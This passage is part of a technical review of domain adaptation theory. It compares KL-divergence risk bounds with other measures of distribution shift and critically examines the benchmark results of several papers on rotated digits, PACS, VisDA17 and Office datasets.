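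The inequality doesn't strictly justify this method. The pseudo-labels come from a classifier trained on the true source labels, so W̃ depends on those labels indirectly. The dependence on any single label may be weak, but Wang and Mao don't bound it. They chose the method partly because an earlier alternative, in which an auxiliary network predicts gradients, was unstable and hard to tune for domain adaptation.

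Both regularisers act on the information term in Theorem 5.1 but don't address the conditional term. If an encoder has swapped two classes, the main classifier will give the target images the wrong pseudo-labels and the auxiliary classifier will learn the same mistake.

### Choosing between models with a few target labels

A small number of labelled target examples can help choose between models trained on the source, but only if the models differ enough in target risk. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) works out how large the difference must be for linear regression with squared error. Each candidate model uses a different subset of the inputs. For instance, one skin cancer model might use only known causes, while another might also use a symptom that could appear differently in a new group of patients.

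With q candidates and n_T labelled target examples, the method of Kostin and colleagues can match the best candidate when risks differ by an amount of order (ln q)/n_T, provided there is enough source data to train the candidates and the shift in the inputs is limited. Ordinary cross-validation may need a difference of order 1/√n_T. Ignoring constants, choosing between two models whose risks differ by 0.01 would take about 100 labelled examples with their method and about 10,000 with cross-validation.

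They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. Even with only two candidates and unlimited source data, a learner can't reliably match the better one if the difference between them is much smaller than 1/n_T.

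## How KL compares with other measures of shift

Most upper bounds on target risk are the sum of the source risk, a measure of how much the inputs differ, and a term for how much the labels differ. The choice of measure determines which losses the bound covers and whether a learner can estimate the input difference from unlabelled data.

### Total variation and the HΔH-divergence

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved two bounds for classifiers with two labels. Let $f_S(x)$ and $f_T(x)$ be the probability of label 1 given x in each domain. The first bound uses total variation:

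$$R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+\mathrm{TV}(p_T(x),p_S(x))+\min\{\mathbb{E}_S|f_S-f_T|,\ \mathbb{E}_T|f_S-f_T|\}.$$

Nguyen and colleagues restate the bound with twice the total variation, but the factor of two is unnecessary when total variation ranges from 0 to 1. The bound's last term never exceeds 1, even when a new label in the target would make KL's conditional term infinite.

Total variation is very hard to estimate. Two sets of photographs from the same camera share no images, so the total variation between the samples is 1 even though the domains are identical. Acuna, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning*, note that total variation cannot be estimated from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and that it counts every event, including those no available classifier could respond to.

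The second bound counts only events on which two classifiers from the class H disagree:

$$d_{H\Delta H}=\sup_{h,h'\in H}\big|P_S[h\ne h']-P_T[h\ne h']\big|,\qquad R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+d_{H\Delta H}+\lambda^*,$$

where λ* is the joint optimal error. This HΔH-divergence can't exceed total variation. Samples can estimate it if H has a finite VC dimension, the largest number of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. But finding the two classifiers is difficult when H consists of deep networks. DANN's discriminator began as a practical substitute for that search.

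### Discrepancy distance

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, replaced the disagreement rate with an average loss, which extends the idea to regression:

$$\mathrm{disc}(T,S)=\max_{h,h'\in H}\big|\mathbb{E}_T[\ell(h,h')]-\mathbb{E}_S[\ell(h,h')]\big|.$$

With the 0/1 loss, this is the HΔH-divergence. Write $h_S^*$ and $h_T^*$ for the best models in the class on each domain. For a symmetric loss that obeys the triangle inequality, their Theorem 8 gives

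$$R_T(h)\le R_T(h_T^*)+\mathbb{E}_S[\ell(h,h_S^*)]+\mathrm{disc}(T,S)+\mathbb{E}_S[\ell(h_S^*,h_T^*)].$$

(The printed proof averages the last term over the target instead, but applying the discrepancy to h and $h_T^*$ gives the theorem as stated, so both versions hold.)

Theorem 8 includes the unavoidable error once, while the bound with λ* can include it three times. If a single model is best in both domains and has a 10% error rate in each, Theorem 8 limits its target error to 10% plus the discrepancy, and the other bound gives 30% plus the discrepancy. Nguyen and colleagues object that the best possible target risk is unknown, whereas the source risk can be estimated from labelled data.

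The discrepancy can be zero between very different distributions. If the models are linear functions of one number and the loss is squared error, the discrepancy depends only on the average square of the input. A coin that gives −1 or 1 and a standard normal distribution both have an average square of 1, so their discrepancy is zero, although the KL divergence between them is infinite.

The discrepancy is also easier to estimate than KL. With 10,000 unlabelled examples from each domain, a loss between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence, the sampling terms in the bound of Mansour and colleagues come to 0.09, plus an allowance for how well the hypothesis class can fit random noise. They also use the discrepancy to choose weights for the source examples, which for the 0/1 loss means solving a linear program.

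### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance, $W_1$, is the smallest average distance that examples must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the loss is L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving an example by one unit changes its loss by at most L. If we pair each target example with the source example it moves to, the average losses can differ by at most L times the average distance:

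$$R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+L\,W_1(T,S).$$

Here the examples include their labels, so the distance must also measure how far apart two labels are. A version for inputs alone follows from the discrepancy. If every model in a regression class is K-Lipschitz, the absolute difference between any two models is 2K-Lipschitz, so the discrepancy is at most $2K\,W_1(p_T(x),p_S(x))$.

The Wasserstein distance suits domains that lie close together without overlapping. If every source input is a whole number and every target input is a whole number plus 0.001, the Wasserstein distance can be as small as 0.001 while the KL divergence is infinite. But the 0/1 loss isn't Lipschitz for such inputs, because a tiny change in the input can turn a correct answer into a mistake.

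An encoder can also make the Wasserstein distance small without aligning anything. Multiplying every feature by 0.01 reduces the distance a hundredfold, but a classifier that compensates with larger weights has a value of L a hundred times as high. Training on the Wasserstein distance therefore requires controlling the slope of the classifier, and usually that of a second network used to estimate the distance. By contrast, KL divergence doesn't change when features and noise are rescaled together.

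Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, bound the effect of a joint change in label frequencies and in the appearance of each class. By "marginal" they mean the label frequencies, and by "conditional" the distribution of features given the label. They study domain generalisation, where the learner has labelled data from several domains but no data from the target. Training holds out one domain at a time and treats it as the target. If $r_S(c)$ is the average source loss on class c, their Theorem 3.2 gives

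$$R_T\le R_S+\sum_c|p_T(c)-p_S(c)|\,r_S(c)+L\sum_c p_T(c)\,W_1\big(p_T(z|c),p_S(z|c)\big).$$

In the version of the ones and sevens example where sevens rise from 50% to 90%, each class looks the same as before, so the last sum is zero. The classifier misreads 10% of sevens and 30% of ones in the source, so the first sum is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.16. The limit on the target error is 36%, compared with 59% for the best limit based on KL. The actual error falls from 20% to 12%. The theorem's limit doesn't reflect this improvement because it uses the absolute value of each change in frequency.

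Their next result, Theorem 3.3, is much weaker. It says that the last sum, without the factor L, is at most a training loss plus a measure of scatter plus the diameter of the feature space. But no Wasserstein distance can exceed the diameter, and the other two terms are never negative, so the inequality holds whatever the training loss is. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that lowering this loss will lower the target error, and the evidence for that has to come from Yeom and colleagues' experiments.

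### Jensen–Shannon, chi-squared and Rényi divergences

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each domain with the distribution halfway between them. The total variation from either domain to the halfway point is half of TV(T,S), so Pinsker's inequality gives, in nats,

$$R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+M\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{JS}(T,S)}.$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between domains with no overlap is ln 2, its maximum, however far apart they are, so an optimiser can't use it to measure whether they are getting closer.

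The chi-squared divergence depends on the importance weight w = p_T/p_S of each source example:

$$\chi^2(T\|S)=\mathbb{E}_S[(w-1)^2],\qquad |R_T(h)-R_S(h)|\le\sqrt{\chi^2(T\|S)\,\mathrm{Var}_S(\ell)}.$$

The bound follows from applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the gap, which is the source average of $(w-1)(\ell-R_S)$. The bound depends on how much the loss varies on the source, which we can measure using labelled source data.

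Rényi divergences form a family indexed by an order α:

$$D_\alpha(T\|S)=\frac1{\alpha-1}\ln\mathbb{E}_S[w^\alpha].$$

As α approaches 1 this becomes KL(T‖S), and at α = 2 it is ln(1 + χ²). For α above 1 and a loss between 0 and M, Hölder's inequality gives

$$R_T(h)\le M^{1/\alpha}\big(e^{D_\alpha(T\|S)}R_S(h)\big)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

In this bound, the source risk multiplies the divergence, so a model with zero source risk also has zero target risk if the divergence is finite. As α grows, the bound approaches the density-ratio bound of Wu and colleagues, in which target risk is at most the largest weight times the source risk. *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) uses this family to extend guarantees for learning from several sources to targets that aren't mixtures of those sources.

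The second-order divergence also measures how useful source data remain after reweighting. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, prove guarantees for weighted training when the average squared weight, 1 + χ², is finite. For losses between 0 and M, the standard error of a weighted average of n losses is at most $M\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)/n}$. In the earlier example, where one kind of image makes up 0.1% of the source and half of the target, the average squared weight is about 250, so 10,000 source images are worth about 40 target images. The KL divergence is 2.8 nats, too high for Pinsker's inequality to limit the error. Yet if the weights are known and the distribution of labels given inputs is unchanged, a million labelled source images are enough to estimate a fixed model's target error with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points.

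### The bounds on one example

The last column of this table applies each bound to the version of the ones and sevens example where bars become more common. The source error is 20% and the true target error is 23%. The class H contains every rule that uses only the bar, and the Wasserstein distance treats any two different combinations of bar and digit as 1 apart.

| Measure | What the bound needs | How to estimate it on inputs or representations | Limit on target error |
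|---|---|---|---|
| KL(T‖S) | Bounded or subgaussian loss; conditional term | Densities from a probabilistic encoder | 46% |
| Total variation | Bounded loss; change in label probabilities | Impossible for arbitrary distributions | 44% |
| HΔH-divergence | 0/1 loss; λ* | Search for two classifiers | 87% |
| Discrepancy distance | Triangle inequality; best models in both domains | Search for two models | 47% |
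| Wasserstein | Lipschitz loss; labels included in the distance | Network with a limited slope | 44% |
| Jensen–Shannon | Bounded loss; labels included in the divergence | Discriminator | 47% |
| Chi-squared | Finite loss variance; labels included in the weights | Density ratios | 40% |

The HΔH bound is the loosest because λ* alone is 0.43 in this example.

### Whether a small KL makes the others small

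One argument for penalising KL is that it limits many of its rivals:

$$d_{H\Delta H}\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(T\|S)}.$$

The discrepancy is at most M times the total variation, the Wasserstein distance is at most the diameter of the space times the total variation, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits is at most the total variation. If the loss and the space are bounded, an encoder that reduces KL towards zero therefore also reduces all of these towards zero.

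The argument doesn't favour KL over every other measure. Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, cite the inequality KL ≤ ln(1 + χ²) ≤ χ², so chi-squared bounds KL. The reverse doesn't hold. For example, if the source is a standard normal distribution and the target has the same mean but a variance of 2, KL(T‖S) is only 0.15 nats, while the chi-squared divergence is infinite. If bounding other measures were the only consideration, penalising chi-squared would be better than penalising KL.

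A measure that bounds the others from above is also larger, or at least gives a looser bound on error, and may respond mostly to differences that don't affect error. Suppose every classifier in H crops off an image's border before reading the digit. The border's brightness is normal with unit variance and a mean of 0 in the source and 10 in the target, and nothing else changes. Each classifier's error is then the same in both domains, but the KL divergence on the images is 50 nats, so the KL bound is uninformative. The HΔH-divergence is zero, because any two classifiers disagree equally often in both domains.

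Computing KL on representations handles this example, since an encoder that crops the border reduces the divergence to zero. But it doesn't help with differences that remain in the representation but that the final classifier can't detect. In the earlier example of 200 points that alternate between the domains, KL is infinite, while the HΔH-divergence for threshold classifiers is at most 0.01. If every point in the left half had label 1 and every point in the right half had label 0, one threshold would classify them all correctly, and the small HΔH-divergence would be correct. With the original labels, however, λ* is at least 0.99. A restricted measure can therefore safely ignore a difference only if λ* is small.

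The restriction also matters less for flexible models. A large network can separate almost any two regions, which brings its HΔH-divergence close to total variation. A better argument for using KL in training is that a probabilistic encoder makes it possible to estimate KL without a second network.

### Objections to the older bounds

Nguyen and colleagues criticise the bounds of Ben-David and colleagues and of Mansour and colleagues for excluding classification with more than two labels. They also consider these bounds impractical unless the labelling function is known, and point out that the common log loss doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

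Later work removes the restriction to two classes. The 0/1 loss obeys the triangle inequality for any number of classes, so the same proof applies. Acuna et al. and Wang and Mao both treat classification with many classes.

The need for a labelling function limits only some of these bounds. Acuna and colleagues still define risk by comparing a model with such a function, using the most probable label when labels are noisy. Wang and Mao define risk on the actual labels, so their bound holds even when labels are noisy. The λ* in their bound depends on target labels, as does the conditional term in Nguyen and colleagues' own bound.

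Wang and Mao's 2024 bounds keep the triangle inequality, but Dhouib and Maghsudi relax it in a way that covers the log loss. Their condition involves two losses, $\ell_1$ for a model that outputs probabilities and $\ell_2$ for one that outputs labels:

$$\ell_1(u,y_1)-\ell_2(y_2,y_1)\le\ell_1(u,y_2).$$

If the log loss lies between 0 and M, changing the label changes the loss by at most M. The condition then holds with the log loss as $\ell_1$ and M times the 0/1 loss as $\ell_2$. For a classifier g and the labels $h_g$ that it considers most probable, this gives

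$$R_T^{\log}(g)\le\mathbb{E}_T\big[-\ln g(h_g(x)\,|\,x)\big]+M\,R_T^{0/1}(h_g).$$

The first term measures how unsure the classifier is of its own answers, and it can be estimated from unlabelled target data. Any of the bounds on error rates also bounds the second term. If the first term is 0.1, M is 3 and the target error is at most 10%, the target log loss is at most 0.4.

### From a formula to a discriminator

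Acuna and colleagues built an adversarial training method for the whole family of f-divergences. Each member has a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0:

$$D_\phi(T\|S)=\mathbb{E}_S\big[\phi(p_T/p_S)\big].$$

KL uses φ(r) = r ln r, and chi-squared uses (r − 1)². The conjugate of φ is $\phi^*(t)=\sup_r\{rt-\phi(r)\}$, so φ(r) is at least rt − φ*(t) for every t. If we replace r with the density ratio and t with a function g, and average over the source, we get

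$$D_\phi(T\|S)=\sup_g\big\{\mathbb{E}_T[g]-\mathbb{E}_S[\phi^*(g)]\big\}.$$

Estimating the divergence now means finding the best g, which a network can learn. For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, this is the same as training a discriminator to tell the domains apart. Acuna and colleagues write the two domains in the opposite order, but the method is otherwise the same:

1. The encoder processes images from both domains, and the main classifier predicts a class for each.
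2. A second classifier with the same architecture gives every class a score. The program uses only the score of the class that the main classifier predicted, and this score determines g.
3. The second classifier changes its weights to increase the expression in braces.
4. The encoder and main classifier change theirs to reduce the source loss plus a multiple of that expression.

An image predicted to be a 7 is therefore tested differently from an image predicted to be a 1. DANN's discriminator scores all images with the same function, regardless of the main classifier's prediction.

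The accompanying theory adds an absolute value. For a loss between 0 and 1, Theorem 2 limits the rise in risk to λ* plus

$$\sup_{h'\in H}\big|\mathbb{E}_S[\ell(h,h')]-\mathbb{E}_T[\phi^*(\ell(h,h'))]\big|,$$

and Lemma 1 claims that this quantity never exceeds the f-divergence. Wang and Mao point out that the lemma is wrong, because an expression whose largest value is small can still have very negative values. For KL, φ*(t) is $e^{t-1}$. If the domains are identical and h' is the same as h, the loss is zero and the expression is $-e^{-1}$, or −0.37. Its absolute value is 0.37, but the true divergence is zero.

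The mistake affects the conclusion, because the theorem and the lemma together would limit the rise in risk to the KL divergence plus λ*. If a coin's chance of heads rises from 50% to 51%, the divergence is only 0.0002 nats, but the error of a model that is wrong only on heads rises by 0.01. If the class also contains a perfect model, λ* is zero and the rise in error exceeds the supposed limit. A correct general bound needs the square root of the divergence.

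### The corrected version and its KL variant

The training method of Acuna and colleagues leaves out the absolute value, so the flaw is in its justification. Wang and Mao define a measure closer to what the program computes, called f-domain discrepancy. They drop the absolute value and allow the loss to be multiplied by any number t and shifted by any constant. For KL, the best shift turns the expression into the Donsker–Varadhan formula:

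$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{h,H}(T\|S)=\sup_{h'\in H,\,t}\Big\{t\,\mathbb{E}_T[\ell(h,h')]-\ln\mathbb{E}_S\big[e^{t\ell(h,h')}\big]\Big\}.$$

With the 0/1 loss, this is the largest binary KL divergence between the rates at which h disagrees with another model in the two domains. It can't exceed the ordinary KL divergence, and it is zero in the example of the cropped border. It therefore combines KL with the restriction to a model class. For a loss between 0 and 1, Corollary 4.1 gives

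$$R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{h,H}(T\|S)}+\lambda^*.$$

Hoeffding's lemma allows a constant of 1/2 instead of 2 under the square root, which halves the square-root term. At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, the bound on the increase in error falls from 0.20 + λ* to 0.10 + λ*.

Wang and Mao also derive a bound without a square root by considering only models with low source error. If h and all of these models have almost no source error, the divergence term is 0.79 times the restricted divergence, or 0.016 when the restricted divergence is 0.02 nats. This bound is closer to the training objective, which penalises the divergence rather than its square root.

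### Results by divergence

Both papers tested their methods on MNIST and USPS digits, on Office-31, and on Office-Home, a set of 15,500 pictures in four styles, including clip art and photographs. These are average target accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Digits | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 93.3 | 82.2 | 57.6 |
| Acuna and colleagues, Jensen–Shannon | 96.6 | 88.8 | 66.8 |
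| Acuna and colleagues, chi-squared | 96.3 | 89.2 | 68.3 |
| Wang and Mao, KL | 96.9 | 89.8 | 69.4 |
| Wang and Mao, chi-squared | 96.4 | 89.7 | 69.2 |
| Wang and Mao, both directions of KL | 97.1 | 90.1 | 70.2 |

The design of the discriminator made more difference than the choice of divergence. The first version by Acuna and colleagues minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as DANN does, but is 9.2 points more accurate on Office-Home. Switching from Jensen–Shannon to chi-squared raised accuracy by only 1.5 points there and lowered it by 0.3 points on digits.

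The ranking of divergences also depends on the formula used to estimate them. Acuna and colleagues found chi-squared best overall on Office-31, but with Wang and Mao's formula, KL was slightly ahead on all three benchmarks. KL's leads of 0.1 to 0.5 points are small for averages over three runs. Using both directions of KL gave the highest averages but requires tuning two weights.

Wang and Mao fixed t at 1 in these experiments, since a network with unbounded scores can do the scaling itself. Approximating the best t gave slightly lower accuracy on every benchmark. When they restored the absolute value with chi-squared, the estimated divergence grew out of control during training in both tasks where they tried it.

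Nguyen and colleagues' penalty also combines both directions of KL but uses no adversary. It reached 85.3% on Office-31, above DANN but 4.8 points below Wang and Mao's version.

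## What the experiments show

The KL penalty raised accuracy on digits tilted by 75 degrees from 22.3% to 68.1%. This was the largest gain over ordinary training in the experiments that Nguyen and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2022. They compared the penalty with source-only training and with four other methods of marginal alignment:

- DANN trains the encoder against a discriminator that tries to tell the domains apart.
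- MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) uses Gaussian kernels to compare how similar representations are within and between the domains.
- CORAL matches the means and covariances of the representations.
- WD trains a second network to estimate the Wasserstein distance, which the encoder then reduces.

### Rotated digits

All models learned from labelled upright digits and, apart from the source-only ones, from unlabelled tilted digits. These are average accuracies in per cent on held-out tilted digits, over three runs:

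| Method | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 97.5 | 84.1 | 53.9 | 34.2 | 22.3 | 58.4 |
| Source only, probabilistic encoder | 96.8 | 83.2 | 51.3 | 31.4 | 20.7 | 56.7 |
| DANN | 97.3 | 90.6 | 68.7 | 30.8 | 19.0 | 61.3 |
| MMD | 97.5 | 95.3 | 73.6 | 44.2 | 32.1 | 68.6 |
| CORAL | 97.1 | 82.3 | 56.0 | 30.8 | 27.1 | 58.7 |
| WD | 96.7 | 93.1 | 64.1 | 41.4 | 27.6 | 64.6 |
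| KL | 97.8 | 97.1 | 93.4 | 75.5 | 68.1 | 86.4 |

There is almost no room for improvement at 15 degrees, where KL beats MMD, the best of the other methods, by 0.3 points. KL's lead grows to 36 points at 75 degrees. DANN does worse than source-only training at the two largest angles.

Without the penalty, the probabilistic encoder performs slightly worse than an ordinary one, so it does not explain the gain. The penalty may also lead the encoder to add noise, but noise alone seems unlikely to account for 46 points.

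A target accuracy of 68.1% also means that the domains still differ after training. If the model misclassifies 2% of upright digits and the encoder's noise rarely changes its answers, the binary KL bound implies a divergence of at least 0.64 nats between the two domains' joint distributions of representations and labels. Nguyen and colleagues report accuracies but not final divergences, so it isn't clear how this divides between the marginal and conditional terms. Their two-dimensional plots of the representations for the 45-degree task show tilted digits much closer to upright digits of the same class after KL training than after DANN or MMD. This suggests that KL training rarely swaps classes at that angle, but they show no such plot for 75 degrees.

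### Renderings, photographs and sketches

The other tests use more varied images. The digits column in the next table averages three tasks: MNIST to USPS, USPS to MNIST, and SVHN to MNIST. VisDA17 has more than 280,000 images in 12 classes, with renderings of 3D models as the source and real images as the target. PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, which give 12 ordered source-target pairs.

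| Method | Digits | VisDA17 | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 64.6 | 39.1 | 60.6 |
| DANN | 84.3 | 57.7 | 62.6 |
| MMD | 89.7 | 62.8 | 66.3 |
| CORAL | 80.2 | 39.5 | 56.3 |
| WD | 72.3 | 38.9 | 57.4 |
| KL | 96.0 | 70.6 | 69.1 |

KL has the highest average in every column, but its lead on PACS is small and uneven:

| PACS task | Source only | MMD | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs to art | 65.7 | 67.7 | 75.5 |
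| Photographs to cartoons | 29.1 | 47.4 | 67.7 |
| Photographs to sketches | 38.0 | 59.7 | 64.5 |
| Art to photographs | 94.3 | 94.5 | 95.4 |
| Art to cartoons | 66.1 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| Art to sketches | 53.6 | 62.1 | 67.4 |
| Cartoons to photographs | 82.0 | 80.8 | 83.1 |
| Cartoons to art | 69.7 | 79.5 | 83.3 |
| Cartoons to sketches | 72.2 | 74.1 | 68.2 |
| Sketches to photographs | 49.3 | 45.1 | 39.1 |
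| Sketches to art | 41.3 | 40.0 | 48.2 |
| Sketches to cartoons | 66.7 | 65.7 | 63.5 |

Nearly two thirds of the total gain over source-only training comes from two tasks, photographs to cartoons and photographs to sketches. Without the cartoon task, the average lead over MMD would fall from 2.7 points to 1.1.

In three tasks, accuracy was lower with the KL penalty than with no adaptation, by 10 points when transferring from sketches to photographs. Average accuracy over the three transfers from sketches was 52.4% for source-only training and 50.3% for both MMD and KL. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that sketches are hard to transfer from because they are black lines on a white background, while the other domains have colour. Different class frequencies, lost details and misplaced classes could each produce such a result, and a breakdown of the errors by class would help to tell them apart.

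Nguyen and colleagues attribute the success of MMD and KL partly to stable training, since neither uses an adversary. But on Office-31, MMD averaged only 78.0%, about 4 points below the adversarial DANN, and they acknowledge that KL's result there was not state of the art. They deliberately left out the methods with the best results at the time, which use pseudo-labels to align each class separately, and conjecture that KL could replace the distance measure in those methods.

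### Ablations

Most of the improvement remains without the auxiliary term, KL(S‖T). Dropping it lowers average accuracy on rotated digits from 86.4% to 83.5%. Accuracy falls by about 6 points at 60 and 75 degrees but does not fall at 15. Average accuracy on the three digit tasks falls from 96.0% to 95.1%, and accuracy on VisDA17 falls by 2.7 points to 67.8%. These results are all still better than MMD's.

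Nguyen and colleagues conclude that KL(T‖S) produces most of the improvement. That is true of their objective, but the ablation doesn't show that KL(T‖S) is the better direction, because they didn't train a model on KL(S‖T) alone. Removing the auxiliary term on rotated digits also cuts the total weight on divergence from 0.4 to 0.3, which may explain some of the drop in performance. The experiments don't test the argument about mode-seeking either, because none uses a target that resembles only part of the source, such as the urban buildings in their example.

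Minibatch size affects accuracy less than one might expect from the bias in the estimate. On the 45-degree task, accuracy was 93.4% with batches of 256 or 128 images, 93.3% with 64, and 89.5% with 32.

### How fair the comparison is

Most of the baselines come from code by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, who argued that differences in datasets, architectures and model selection had made comparisons between such methods unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues used their code for source-only training, DANN, MMD and CORAL, and their own for WD. They tuned each method separately with a random search. Even so, the search was not the same for every method:

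| Setting | KL | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size, rotated digits and digits | 256 | 8 to 512 |
| Batch size, VisDA17 and PACS | 256 | 8 to 45 |
| Alignment weight, rotated digits and digits | 0.3 and 0.1, fixed | MMD and CORAL 0.001 to 0.1; DANN and WD 0.01 to 100 |
| Representation size, VisDA17 and PACS | 16 | 16, 128, 256 or 512 |

On VisDA17 and PACS, no baseline could use a batch of more than 45 images. Estimates of how two distributions differ are noisier with fewer images, and the KL method lost about 4 points on one digit task when its batch shrank to 32. Some of its 7.8-point lead over MMD on VisDA17 could therefore come from batch size. But if every method trains for the same number of passes through the data, a baseline with small batches makes about 6 to 32 times as many updates, which may have helped it. Only running the baselines with batches of 256 would show whether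 batch size explains part of the lead.

The alignment weights may be a problem on the digit tasks, where the leads are largest, though the batch sizes are not. The experiments validated on held-out source images and used no target labels for training or validation, which follows the rules of unsupervised domain adaptation. But source accuracy is a poor guide to which model classifies tilted digits best, and it can favour a small alignment weight, since alignment tends to make the source harder to classify. Selecting by source accuracy could therefore have given the baselines weak alignment, while the KL weights stayed at 0.3 and 0.1, which Nguyen and colleagues list without a search range.

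The search for MMD and CORAL also stopped at a weight of 0.1. The penalties have different scales, so this limit may have been high enough. But CORAL was within half a point of source-only training on both rotated digits and VisDA17, as one would expect if the penalty had too little weight. Nguyen and colleagues instead attribute this to CORAL matching only means and covariances.

The theory may also not fully apply to the trained models. A minimum class probability keeps the log loss bounded, but the paper mentions it only in a footnote, as an option, and the experimental settings give no value for M. Without that minimum, the bound covers only the models' error rates, not their log loss.

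### Tuning without target labels

Selecting a model is difficult for every method in this field. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) reports that most papers it considers choose their models by accuracy on labelled target data (an "oracle"), which a real user wouldn't have. It compares eight ways of choosing without target labels on a million saved models from ten adaptation algorithms, with 100 hyperparameter settings each. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) describes the situation as a mini "replication crisis".

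The problem grows with the number of hyperparameters. *Tune it the Right Way* (2021) points out that methods with many hyperparameters are hard to validate, and that some may perform very well at their best setting even though no unsupervised criterion can find that setting. Its recommendations include publishing the tuning code and, for such methods, using a small set of target labels.

This favours the KL penalty, which adds only two weights to tune. But their values still matter, and on PACS a user who relied on source accuracy would not have known that the penalty was lowering accuracy on photographs by 10 points.

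### Adding the regularisers

Wang and Mao added their two regularisers, the gradient penalty and the control on label memorisation, to both source-only and KL training. These are the average accuracies in per cent:

| Training | Rotated digits | Digits | VisDA17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 58.4 | 64.6 | 39.1 |
| Source only, gradient penalty | 61.2 | 77.5 | – |
| Source only, label control | 59.6 | 77.9 | – |
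| KL | 86.4 | 96.0 | 70.6 |
| KL, gradient penalty | 91.2 | 96.8 | 71.9 |
| KL, label control | 89.6 | 96.5 | 71.3 |

On rotated digits, most of the improvement over plain KL came at the largest angles. The gradient penalty raised accuracy from 75.5% to 88.0% at 60 degrees and from 68.1% to 78.1% at 75 degrees. Label control reached 83.0% and 73.6% at the same angles. Results at 60 degrees varied a lot between runs, with error bars of about 8 points for both regularisers.

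The comparison with plain KL is unreliable because Wang and Mao selected their models by accuracy on labelled target validation data. They copied the figures for source-only training, KL and the other baselines from Nguyen and colleagues, whose paper describes validation on the source. Wang and Mao say their other settings exactly follow that paper. If Nguyen and colleagues' description is accurate, only the results with regularisers come from models selected using target labels.

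On MNIST to USPS, source-only training reached 91.3% accuracy with the gradient penalty and 73.1% without it, while DANN reached 90.7%. The penalty may account for the full 18-point gain, or much of the gain may come from stopping training when accuracy on USPS was highest. A run without the penalty but with the same stopping rule would separate the two effects, but the table's only figure for training without the penalty is the copied 73.1%.

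The results also depend on the weight of the gradient penalty. At 60 degrees, weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 gave 88.0%, 82.8% and 80.1%. For SVHN to MNIST, 0.3 was best, with 93.8%, although the three weights differed by less than a point. The main results match those from the best weight for each task, which a user without target labels would have to guess.

These experiments give some outside support to the KL method, since another group built on its code and obtained similar or higher accuracies with it. They are not a replication, because even the ablation on the gradient penalty, which includes a weight of zero, has the same accuracies and error bars in that group's paper as in the original.

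Wang and Mao also varied the amount of unlabelled target data when adapting from SVHN to MNIST. Accuracy rose as they added images, but only marginally once they had used about half of those available.

### Whether divergence predicts the drop in accuracy

If divergence is a good guide to error, then models should lose more accuracy on targets that are further from the source. Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Divergences*, tested this on language tasks. They trained DistilBERT, a compact pretrained language model, on text from one domain and measured how much worse it did on the others. The domains included emails, weblogs, broadcast news and reviews of various products. Across 130 combinations of source and target, they correlated the drop with 12 measures of divergence, including these:

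| Measure | Part-of-speech tagging | Named entities | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, word frequencies | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Jensen–Shannon, word frequencies | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Classifier that tells the domains apart | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Wasserstein | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| CORAL | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

KL is a useful predictor for sentiment and a modest one for the other two tasks. In a linear fit, a correlation of 0.39 would explain about 15% of the variation in the drop, and one of 0.72 about half. No measure was best on all three tasks. Kashyap and colleagues computed KL between the frequencies of the 10,000 most common words, not between learned representations. Their result therefore concerns how much the texts differ rather than the marginal term that training reduces.

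They also advise caution about what counts as a domain, because when they grouped texts by similarity, many texts in one dataset were about as close to another dataset as to their own. Differences in label frequencies may also have affected the correlations. The 130 combinations reuse a small number of datasets, eight for each tagging task and five for sentiment, so they provide less evidence than 130 independent comparisons would.

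*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) found weaker relations on a wider range of tasks. For fine-tuned models, the correlation between Jensen–Shannon divergence and the drop from source to target performance was 0.43 for sentiment analysis and 0.53 for one other task. On the other five tasks, including question answering, it was between −0.02 and 0.09. The drop on those five depended mostly on the relative difficulty of the two domains, measured as the difference in performance between a model trained and tested on the source and one trained and tested on the target. The correlation between the drop and this difference was at least 0.86.

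A symmetric divergence can't capture differences in difficulty between domains. Suppose models trained and tested on the same kind of text reach 90% accuracy on one kind and 80% on another. Moving from the easier text to the harder one tends to lower accuracy and moving the other way to raise it, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same in both directions. If we test every pair both ways, the difference in difficulty adds variation to the drop in accuracy that the divergence can't predict. Measuring the drop relative to a model trained on the target domain removes this effect. The divergence correlated more strongly with this drop on all seven tasks, but while the correlation was 0.73 for sentiment analysis, it was still below 0.2 for four of the tasks.

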